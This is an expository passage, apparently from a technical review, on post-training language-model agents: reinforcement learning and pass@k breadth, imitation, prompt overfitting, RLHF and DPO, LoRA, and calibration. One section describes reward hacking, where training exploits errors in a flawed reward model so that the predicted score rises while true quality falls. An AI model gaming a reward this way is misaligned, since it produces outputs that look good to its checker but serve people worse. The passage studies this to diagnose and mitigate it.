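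Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

To check whether lucky guesses explained the result, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. They did not, since the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. Adding a light KL penalty did not preserve the lost breadth. Pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, and pass@128 was much lower. Their evidence that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model is weaker, because that analysis used only two problems.

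*What Broke & Why* reports that training Qwen3-14B on maths problems with reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and pass@4 through pass@16 by about 4.8 points, but lowered pass@64. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that such training changes a model's output probabilities without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

One reply is that the falling curve reflects how long people train and on which problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a problem with a success rate of 1/8 already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further training on it can barely raise pass@256, but it can narrow the policy. On two hard benchmarks, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

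They then trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. GRPO cannot learn from these problems, because its update is zero when every attempt fails. They instead gave each failed attempt a reward of −1, which shifts probability from those attempts to other responses. After this training, pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above the base model's.

Their final method, which mostly ignores problems the model has already solved, prevented the narrowing but added little breadth. On three of four benchmarks, its pass@256 was within 0.4 points of the base model's. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it was 10 points higher, a difference of three problems out of 30.

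Two other replies concern the training itself. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that narrowing happens because earlier fine-tuning has already shown the model solutions to the same questions. In its experiments, applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. But the maths models of Yue and colleagues also had no fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and they still narrowed. The two studies may differ mainly because k = 32 is often too small for the curves to cross. The other reply is to train for longer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a study, ProRL, in which prolonged training kept expanding what a model could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, while the gains levelled off on others.

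The clearest case of a new ability comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who controlled all of their model's training data. They pre-trained a small network on a made-up grammar in which each step replaces a string such as "dff" with a single symbol. The task was to reduce a long word to one symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, working step by step takes more than 256 tokens, so the model needs shortcuts that merge several steps.

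At the two hardest levels, the pre-trained model solved none of 32 problems, with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps, then began to merge them, and later reused the merged steps on other problems. Whether single steps had appeared in chains during pre-training mattered more than how often they had appeared.

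The result carried over to Qwen3-4B when the task was simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the step-by-step route, given 16 attempts at each. Before GRPO, it rarely solved any of them, even in 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly used a kind of shortcut that training had never required.

This is consistent with the rule that an action with prior probability zero stays at zero, because that rule applies to each situation separately, while a network uses the same weights in all of them. Most of the grammar problems in training were easy enough to solve step by step, and none came from the two hardest levels. The model could therefore learn shortcuts from rewards on easy problems and become more likely to use them on hard problems where it had never earned a reward.

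Agents might gain more from reinforcement learning than maths models do, because they can combine information from several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a search tool. Some questions needed two independent searches, and others needed two in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions and another with SFT on one expert trajectory for each of those questions. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each copy solved at least once in 64 attempts.

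| Test problems | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do on sequential tasks, but the evidence is weak. After GRPO training, the agent solved five sequential questions that the untrained agent had not, and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The trained agent also did slightly worse than the untrained one in single attempts (33.5% against 36.3%), which are what GRPO optimises, so the training may not have worked well. The evidence for a difference between GRPO and SFT is stronger. GRPO solved nine sequential questions that SFT did not, and SFT solved one that GRPO did not. A split at least that uneven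 would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will miss it in 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the problems these experiments count as unsolvable are often ones the model can solve, but rarely. If training raises that success rate to one half, pass@k at a very large k barely changes, but a household agent that gets one try at making dinner goes from almost always failing to succeeding half the time. The lost breadth matters more to a developer who wants to keep training the model, or who can run many attempts and check the results.

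### Compared with imitation

Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k (the number of attempts allowed per problem) they tested, while its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning did not.

Imitating a teacher may change the rest of a model's behavior more than reinforcement learning does. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in its own words with probability 0.3 and in a demonstrator's words with probability 0.001, and a checker accepts both. Reinforcement learning can succeed by making the model always give the first answer, at a KL divergence from the original model of log(1/0.3), or 1.2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model towards the second, at a divergence of log(1,000), or 6.9. Both answers get the same task score, but SFT moves the model much further from its prior.

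Some results fit this argument. The survey on large reasoning models reports that in controlled maths experiments, reinforcement learning preserved several non-mathematical abilities more reliably than SFT did. Chu and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Qu, found that reinforcement learning generalised beyond its training examples in settings where SFT tended to memorise. In the search experiment, the SFT agent produced about 15 different query sequences in 64 attempts per question, compared with 40 for the untrained agent and 46 for the GRPO agent.

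In the same experiment, however, the SFT agent showed no sign of forgetting in maths. It solved more maths problems than either of the others, despite having no maths training. The comparison was also uneven, even though both methods used the same 200 questions. The GRPO agent made 16,000 attempts at them, while the SFT agent learned from 200 demonstrations, all built from the dataset's annotations. More varied demonstrations might have narrowed the SFT agent less.

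Abdulsalam and colleagues separated two factors that usually vary together: whose attempts the model learns from, and whether it learns from failures. They compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only its own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then levelled off while GRPO kept improving, especially on hard problems.

Rejection fine-tuning and GRPO both produced many shortcuts, but most of those from rejection fine-tuning broke the rules of the grammar. The reward depended only on the final symbol, so an attempt with an invalid step could still count as a success, and rejection fine-tuning then trained the model to imitate that step. GRPO made invalid steps less likely when they were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. So at least in this setting, much of GRPO's advantage over imitation came from learning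 from failed attempts.

Developers often use SFT to produce the first successes and then reinforcement learning to make them reliable. Qu cites a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues in which models with higher scores after SFT sometimes ended up weaker than lower-scoring ones after identical reinforcement learning. The study found that pass@k at a large k predicted the final result better than those scores did.

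### Agents that learn the wording of their prompts

Carta and colleagues' trained agent failed when they replaced its commands with synonyms. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, instead changed the prompt around the commands, writing the same information in four formats. The first listed the possible actions, goal, observation and inventory on separate lines, and the second put them in a different order. The third used tags like those of a web page, and the fourth was ordinary prose.

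Aissi and colleagues used PPO to train three models with between 78 million and 1.3 billion parameters for 500,000 steps, in the text grid world and in a game of tidying household objects. In the household game, both Flan-T5 models succeeded more than 90% of the time with the prompt format they had trained on, up from at most 45% before training. Switching from the list to prose cut success by over 30%, and switching from the list to tags had a similar effect in the grid world. They call this prompt overfitting.

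This may be because format affected the models' internal representations far more than content did. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, the representations of two different situations in the same format had a similarity of about 0.99. Those of the same situation in two different formats had a similarity of only 0.38 to 0.54 after training.

Training on all four formats made success more even across formats, but lower than the best result with a single format. The proposed remedy trains the policy on one format and adds a contrastive loss. This loss pushes the representation of a situation closer to that of the same situation in another format than to that of a different situation, and falls to zero once the difference in distance reaches a set margin. The table shows success in the household game with a fifth format that no model had trained on.

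| Model | PPO on four formats | PPO on one format, with contrastive loss on four |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5, 780 million | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 66% | 76% |

The remedy did not always perform best. With the 780-million-parameter model in the grid world, the remedy's average success was 3% lower than that of a competing method. It also requires several wordings of the same situation, which are easy to produce when a program writes the observations but harder when the observations come from real websites.

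Aissi and colleagues also asked the agents questions about the household game. Accuracy at choosing the right object for a task was 48.7% before training, 49.0% after PPO on one format and 63.2% with the contrastive loss. For counting objects, it was 8.8%, 13.4% and 51.6%. They conclude that ordinary PPO makes only superficial changes and teaches the model little about its environment. The questions were a new kind of prompt, however, so an agent that had learned the facts but could use them only in its training format would also have scored badly.

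## What does reinforcement learning from human feedback add, and what can it distort?

Reinforcement learning on task reward needs a score, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a program that computes one. A program can check that an agent served the salad, but it can't easily check that the agent left the kitchen the way its owner likes it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the score from people, who only have to say which of two results they prefer.

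### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and adds three steps:

1. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and people say which they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each output a number, to these choices.
3. Reinforcement learning, often PPO, trains the model to earn a high predicted reward, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the model it started as.

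The second step uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians developed for ranking things by pairwise comparison. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ).

Suppose the agent serves the salad and wipes the board in attempt A, but serves the salad and leaves a mess in attempt B. The reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.0, so it predicts that a person will choose A 38% of the time. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.38, or 0.97, and its gradient raises A's score and lowers B's by equal amounts. With a step size of 1, the scores become 1.12 and 0.38, and the prediction rises to 68%. If 70% of people prefer A, training on many such choices makes the difference between the scores settle at log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The prediction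 depends only on this difference, so adding 10 to both scores would not change it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Under the KL-penalised rule, the best policy is proportional to the prior times exp(r/α), so the reward of an output y must equal α log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every output to that prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference model:

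loss = −log σ( α [ log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) ] ).

Here y₁ is the preferred output, y₂ is the other, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains, DPO replaces the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the agent does not try new outputs during training.

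### What people can tell an agent

In ordinary chat RLHF, no environment responds to the model, so the reply is all a person has to judge. An agent's trajectory also includes the environment's responses, which the agent doesn't fully control. Someone comparing two attempts may therefore prefer one only because the agent started closer to the tomato it had to find.

Human feedback shows which behaviour people want, but only trying actions in the environment shows which ones work. In Huang and colleagues' VirtualHome experiment, the simulator could not run most of the GPT-3 plans that human judges approved, so a reward model fitted to those judgements would have rewarded many plans that fail. But an agent cannot learn just by practising in a kitchen that the owner wants the chopping board wiped. People who watch an attempt can judge both whether it works and whether it is what they want, though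 the information about what works still comes from the environment.

### Early experiments with games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The agents started from random behaviour, without a language model. An episode normally ends when a simulated robot falls over, and the agent could infer from this that falling is bad. The researchers removed such clues, so the agent could learn what its actions did from the environment, but could learn what it ought to do only from people.

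People compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The reward model scored every step, and the Bradley–Terry formula used the sum of those scores over each clip, so comparisons of clips produced a reward for individual steps. The formula also allowed a 10% chance that a person had answered at random.

With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat the same kind of agent trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, without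 anyone writing a reward for it.

When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys. The reward model had learned from early, clumsy play and predicted rewards poorly in the situations that a better player reached.

People also can't express a preference for behaviour that the agent never shows. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) therefore trained agents first on demonstrations and then on preferences, which let them learn games that need a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

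### Choosing one behaviour from a broad prior

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, applied the whole training sequence used for chatbots to an agent in Bleeding Edge, a team-based console game. The prior came from 9,875 hours of recorded gameplay, not from text. A network with GPT-2's architecture and 103 million parameters learned to predict players' controller inputs from screen images.

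At the start of a match, a player appears at one of four points on a small island and makes a run of about ten seconds to one of three jump pads. Players use all three pads, but the researchers wanted an agent that always used a particular one. An agent acting at random never reached any of the pads.

| Training | Attempts that reached any pad |
|---|---|
| Imitating general gameplay | 56% |
| The same, then fine-tuning on 300 successful runs | 89% |
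| The 300 runs only, without general gameplay | about 80% |
| General gameplay, fine-tuning, then preference training | nearly 100% |

General gameplay also taught the agent to recover from mistakes. The fine-tuned agent sometimes missed a pad, hit the wall behind it, turned round and went back, although none of the 300 runs showed this. Agents trained on those runs alone kept running into the wall. Here, a broad prior reduced the compounding-error problem described in the section on demonstrations.

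The fine-tuned agent then made 1,000 attempts, and a program compared them in pairs. The program ranked attempts that reached the chosen pad above those that reached another pad, and ranked failures last. It broke ties in favour of shorter attempts. A reward model built on the agent's internal representations predicted over 90% of new comparisons correctly after training on about 100 comparisons. The researchers estimate that a person could label that many in under an hour.

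A reward model built on random features of the images did much worse. With the right-hand pad as the goal, its accuracy fell to about 20% as the number of comparisons grew. Jelley and colleagues suggest that it had learned to give higher scores to short runs from one starting point, because 84% of the successful runs to that pad began there.

Finally, the agent practised for 9,600 episodes, about a day of play, and the reward model scored each complete attempt. The agent learned to use the left pad consistently but reached the right pad only about 40% of the time. Only 1% of the fine-tuned agent's successful runs to the right pad had begun from the starting points on the right, so half of the episodes offered almost nothing to reinforce. The agent that had not been fine-tuned took more varied routes and learned the two sides more evenly, but it learned more slowly and ended with a lower success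 rate.

Jelley and colleagues fixed this by adding a round of imitation before practice, using the 20% of recorded attempts that the reward model scored highest. With this step, the agent learned to use either pad reliably. They also tried a KL penalty and found it unnecessary, probably because they trained only the last part of the network.

The program that labelled the attempts applied a known rule without error, and it could have supplied the reward directly. The experiment therefore shows that this sequence can recover a clear preference, but not how well it works when people disagree or make mistakes. Human labelling would also take longer, because someone has to watch each attempt. Ranking five attempts at once would help, because it gives ten comparisons, or two per attempt watched, while judging separate pairs gives half a comparison per attempt.

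### Optimising a flawed reward model

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and training can exploit its errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three outputs. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the original model produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score for an irrelevant feature. The table shows the result of the KL-penalised rule if the spurious scores are 0, 0 and 1.

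| Penalty strength α | Share of the worst output | Average predicted reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation helps because the reward model correctly ranks the two common outputs. Stronger optimisation moves probability to the rare output that the reward model overrates. The predicted reward keeps rising after quality starts to fall, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

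The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts how Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented this pattern in 2023. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it again with rewards based on written marking criteria instead of human comparisons. In its medical experiment, a score like the one used in training rose to 72%, while a separate, more trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

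The damage from training against a flawed reward model depends on whether the model's errors favour outputs that training can make more common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that too much of this training will eventually lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount. Such a model is inaccurate but still ranks all outputs correctly, so optimising against it does no harm.

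Several precautions can delay the damage. Developers can keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, which would also have helped the Pong agent. The survey reports that retraining the reward model on these new comparisons slows over-optimisation, although each round brings a smaller gain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes training several reward models and treating their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. An agent may also have a safeguard that a chatbot often lacks, which is an environment that can check the outcome, such as whether the salad was served. The reward model then has to score only what the check leaves out.

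### Why outputs become more alike

Suppose again that 70% of people prefer A to B, and that the original model produces them equally often. With a perfectly fitted reward model, the KL-penalised rule produces A 70% of the time at α = 1, 84% at α = 0.5 and 99.98% at α = 0.1. A small α can therefore make the model almost always produce what only a modest majority prefers, even when the reward model is accurate.

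*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes this to the KL penalty, which uses a single weight for two terms, one that rewards spreading probability widely and one that rewards outputs the original model favours. If these terms get separate weights a and b, the best policy for reward r is proportional to prior^(b/a) × exp(r/a). Raising a then makes the outputs more varied without pulling the model more strongly towards its original preferences. The paper reports that its method, Soft Preference Learning, increased variety in chat and improved the best of several answers to hard maths problems.

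The human preference comparisons themselves can also reduce the variety of a model's responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that annotators tend to favour responses that are already likely under the base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More data of the same kind would not remove this bias.

However, preference training is often not the main cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after each training stage of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Variety here means how much 16 outputs sampled from the same prompt differed in meaning, across 15 tasks. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's variety.

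| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from the written reasoning of only two teacher models, which probably explains its large early loss of variety. DPO had little variety left to remove from Think, but it removed much more from Instruct, whose fine-tuning data came from more sources. The comparisons used for DPO came largely from other models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of human judgement. Some of the loss was also beneficial, since 62% of the drop on one set of programming problems came from eliminating wrong answers.

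When training makes an agent's behavior less varied, some behaviors can almost disappear. Fine-tuning made Jelley and colleagues' agent more successful overall, but the agent then took almost no routes from the right-hand starting points to the right-hand pad, so preference training had few examples of those routes to learn from. An agent that samples a shortlist of actions from a model with less varied outputs faces the same problem, because the samples are more likely to repeat the same action.

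### Confidence after preference training

A model is calibrated if its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. Pre-trained models are usually close to calibrated, but preference training tends to make them overconfident. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the exaggerated majorities described above. A model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on the preferred reply also puts nearly all its probability on one option of a multiple-choice question, whether or not that option is correct.

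In one study, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14% to 20% after preference training. Further fine-tuning on questions from the relevant field, with a method designed to preserve calibration, cut the gap to between 2% and 7% without lowering performance. The study's theory suggests that beyond a certain level of accuracy, a model can improve further only by giving up some calibration.

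*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on maths problems with automatically checked answers made models more overconfident, so human feedback is not the only cause.

Overconfidence matters when an engineer uses the model as a prior over actions, because a more lopsided prior takes more experience to outweigh. But Xiao and colleagues tested only the letters of multiple-choice answers, so their results may not carry over to an agent's commands.

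### Does preference training make models cautious?

An agent that avoids risk may stick to a familiar action when an untried one would be better on average. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful and honest replies, then asked it to describe its attitude to risk as an investor. The original model usually gave a risk-neutral answer, while the fine-tuned one gave a risk-averse answer 98% of the time and invested less in a simulated bet. The result shows that training on only about 180 cautious replies can change a model's answers about money, but it doesn't show that RLHF makes agents avoid risk, because the researchers fine-tuned the model on example replies instead of using RLHF.

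Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, on which a score of 18 or less indicates low tolerance and 33 or more indicates high tolerance. They also asked the models to choose between two lotteries at a time, and checked how well standard economic formulas for risk-taking predicted the choices.

| Model | Score, neutral prompt | Score, cautious prompt | Score, aggressive prompt | Lottery choices predicted |
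|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 60% |

The instruction-tuned models were slightly more cautious than their base versions under a neutral prompt, but their scores differed more between the cautious and aggressive prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that RLHF-aligned models fit the formulas poorly. Their data can't support this, because the two models they place in that group, the last two in the table, specialise in reasoning. They also describe Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as trained to align with human preferences, and the formulas predicted its choices fairly well.

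In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested how 20 models, including versions of Olmo 3 from each training stage, choose between gambles. They found no systematic effect of direct preference optimization (DPO) or of the reinforcement learning that followed it, and suggest that supervised fine-tuning may explain the differences between the reasoning and conversational versions. The gambles were all variations on three pairs, so the study could have missed a small effect.

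Preference training can still change a model's attitude to risk when that is its purpose. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train models to make the choices that a given economic formula prescribes. With a strongly risk-seeking formula, Llama-3.1-8B matched 98% of the prescribed choices after DPO and 75% after supervised fine-tuning. Putting up to 40 examples in the prompt did not help the models they tested. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the DPO and fine-tuning baselines changed measures of risk attitude far less than training on a written constitution, so the choice of training data evidently matters a great deal. The change may also stay within the domain of the training data. After DPO on lotteries, Wang and colleagues' models answered questions about financial risks quite differently, but their answers about health, ethics and recreation changed much less.

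## When is a low-rank update (LoRA) enough?

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, while LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. LoRA doesn't provide a training signal, so it can be combined with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on task reward or RLHF. For example, TWOSOME combined it with PPO, and LaMo combined it with learning from recorded trajectories. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training, but a small addition may not be enough to correct a prior that fits the task badly.

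### How the update works

For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, LoRA uses

W′ = W + (s/r) BA.

B is an m × r matrix and A is an r × n matrix. Here r is the rank and s is a fixed scaling factor, which most papers call α. A maps an input of n numbers to r weighted sums, and B maps those sums to a change in the output. At rank 8, the update depends on the input only through eight weighted sums, though each can have a very large effect on the output.

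A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A and B have 32,768 weights each, so LoRA trains 65,536 weights, 0.39% as many as full fine-tuning. This share rises to 6.25% at rank 128 and 100% at rank 2,048.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the agent begins exactly at its prior. If A also started at zero, neither matrix would ever change, because each matrix's gradient contains the other as a factor.

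After training, an engineer can add the product of A and B to W, and the model runs as fast as the original. The engineer can also store A and B separately as an adapter, so that one server can hold a single copy of the original model and many adapters for different tasks.

LoRA saves memory mostly by not storing gradients and optimizer states for the frozen weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that full fine-tuning needs about 16 gigabytes per billion parameters, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion. It also reports that LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

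The saving in arithmetic is smaller. For each token and each N-by-N matrix, full fine-tuning needs N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to the input, and N² to find the gradient of the weights. LoRA skips the last of these and adds 6Nr multiplications for its own two matrices. With N = 4096 and r = 8, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning the agent also has to generate its attempts, and LoRA does not reduce the computation this takes.

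### Very small updates in reinforcement learning

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. It searched separately in every condition for the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Using one shared learning rate could have made either method look worse than it is.

In the reinforcement-learning experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on maths problems, with a reward for each correct answer. Even at rank 1, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the training runs. A second comparison used Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems. The learning curves were again almost identical, and the model learned to backtrack and check its work with both methods.

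Thinking Machines Lab had expected this because an outcome reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt. The average is 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and about 0.01 bits at 0.1%.

The limit follows from the form of the update. In the basic policy-gradient method, each attempt changes the weights by

(gradient of the attempt's log-probability) × (advantage).

The first factor depends only on the model and its output, both of which are fixed before the reward is known. All the information in the update about which behaviour earns rewards therefore comes from the advantage, which is a single number.

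One of the maths experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Earlier research on synthetic data found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the adapter could store 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the maximum supplied by the rewards.

The argument has limits, some of which Thinking Machines Lab points out. An agent could absorb far more than one bit per attempt if it also learns to predict its environment's observations or earns a separate reward at each step. The argument also considers only the amount of information to be stored. A low-rank matrix may have enough capacity for that information and still be unable to produce the required behaviour.

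Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the strongest components of each weight matrix and combines them using fixed random matrices. It trains only a short list of coefficients for these random matrices, and all layers can share it. Training 13 coefficients (26 bytes) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 76% to 91%.

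They also trained the model on a harder set of problems and tested it on six maths benchmarks.

| Trained parameters | Average accuracy (%) | Share of full fine-tuning's gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.3 | – |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| all 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% |

The first and last rows come from an earlier study with similar settings, so the shares are approximate.

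So few parameters are probably enough because the model needed very little new information. The limit of one bit per attempt cannot fully explain it. Training on the grade-school problems involved about 90,000 attempts, which could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but 13 coefficients of 16 bits each can hold only 208. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, whose pre-training data may have included similar problems.

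These results cover only mathematics. A kitchen agent may have to learn a rule that appears nowhere in its training text, such as a limit of one item per cutting board. Experiments with arithmetic the model already knows are weak evidence of how small an update could teach such a rule.

### Demonstrations take up more room

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model something to learn at every token. The loss on typical training text is around one bit per token, so a demonstration of 2,000 tokens contains up to 2,000 bits, while the outcome of an attempt provides at most one. Ten thousand such demonstrations would contain up to 20 million bits, more than the rank-1 adapter could store. Memorising the text word for word would require storing all of these bits, but learning only its useful patterns should require fewer.

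Morris and colleagues add that reinforcement learning separates useful information from noise. Over many attempts, features that have no effect on the reward tend to cancel out. A model that learns from a demonstration has no reward with which to identify the features that matter, so it has to store the demonstrator's phrasing along with the method. Their experiment supports this for very small updates. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters reached only 83% on the grade-school problems. With 120 parameters it reached 84%, compared with 95% for GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters.

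Thinking Machines Lab also tested supervised fine-tuning on one dataset of instruction-following examples and one of written reasoning. At high ranks, LoRA's loss fell about as fast as full fine-tuning's. At lower ranks, it kept pace at first and then fell more slowly, with the slowdown starting sooner the lower the rank.

LoRA also needs different settings:

- **Learning rate.** The best value was about ten times as high as for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times as high in runs of under 100 steps.
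- **Layers.** The original LoRA paper adapted only attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Thinking Machines Lab got much better results from the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. An attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million.
- **Batch size.** In some experiments, LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning did when each update averaged over many examples, and a higher rank did not help.

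Sources disagree on how sensitive LoRA is to the learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites research that found it more sensitive than full fine-tuning, but in Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement-learning experiments, LoRA worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did.

### Two agent tasks where LoRA fell short

In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow customer-service procedures. They drew each procedure as a flowchart, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote conversations that followed different paths through it. The models learned only from the conversations, not from the flowchart. In the test, Claude played 200 customers and scored each conversation from 1 to 5. The table shows the scores for following the procedure correctly, with a second judge's scores (GPT-4.1) in brackets.

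| Procedure | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 14 nodes | 2.54 (3.64) | 2.10 (3.10) | 4.11 (4.32) |
| Zoom support, 14 nodes | 3.99 (4.34) | 4.14 (4.43) | 4.50 (4.56) |
| Insurance claims, 55 nodes | 1.90 (3.15) | 2.10 (3.33) | 4.47 (4.17) |

The LoRA agents could hold a conversation. In travel booking, they reached an ending at least 95% of the time, but often by skipping a decision or failing to collect information they needed.

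The size of the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA depends heavily on the judge. For insurance claims at rank 128, it was 2.37 points with Claude as the judge and 0.84 with GPT-4.1. Claude had written the training conversations, so its scores may have favoured the model that imitated them most closely. But GPT-4.1 also scored full fine-tuning higher in all three procedures.

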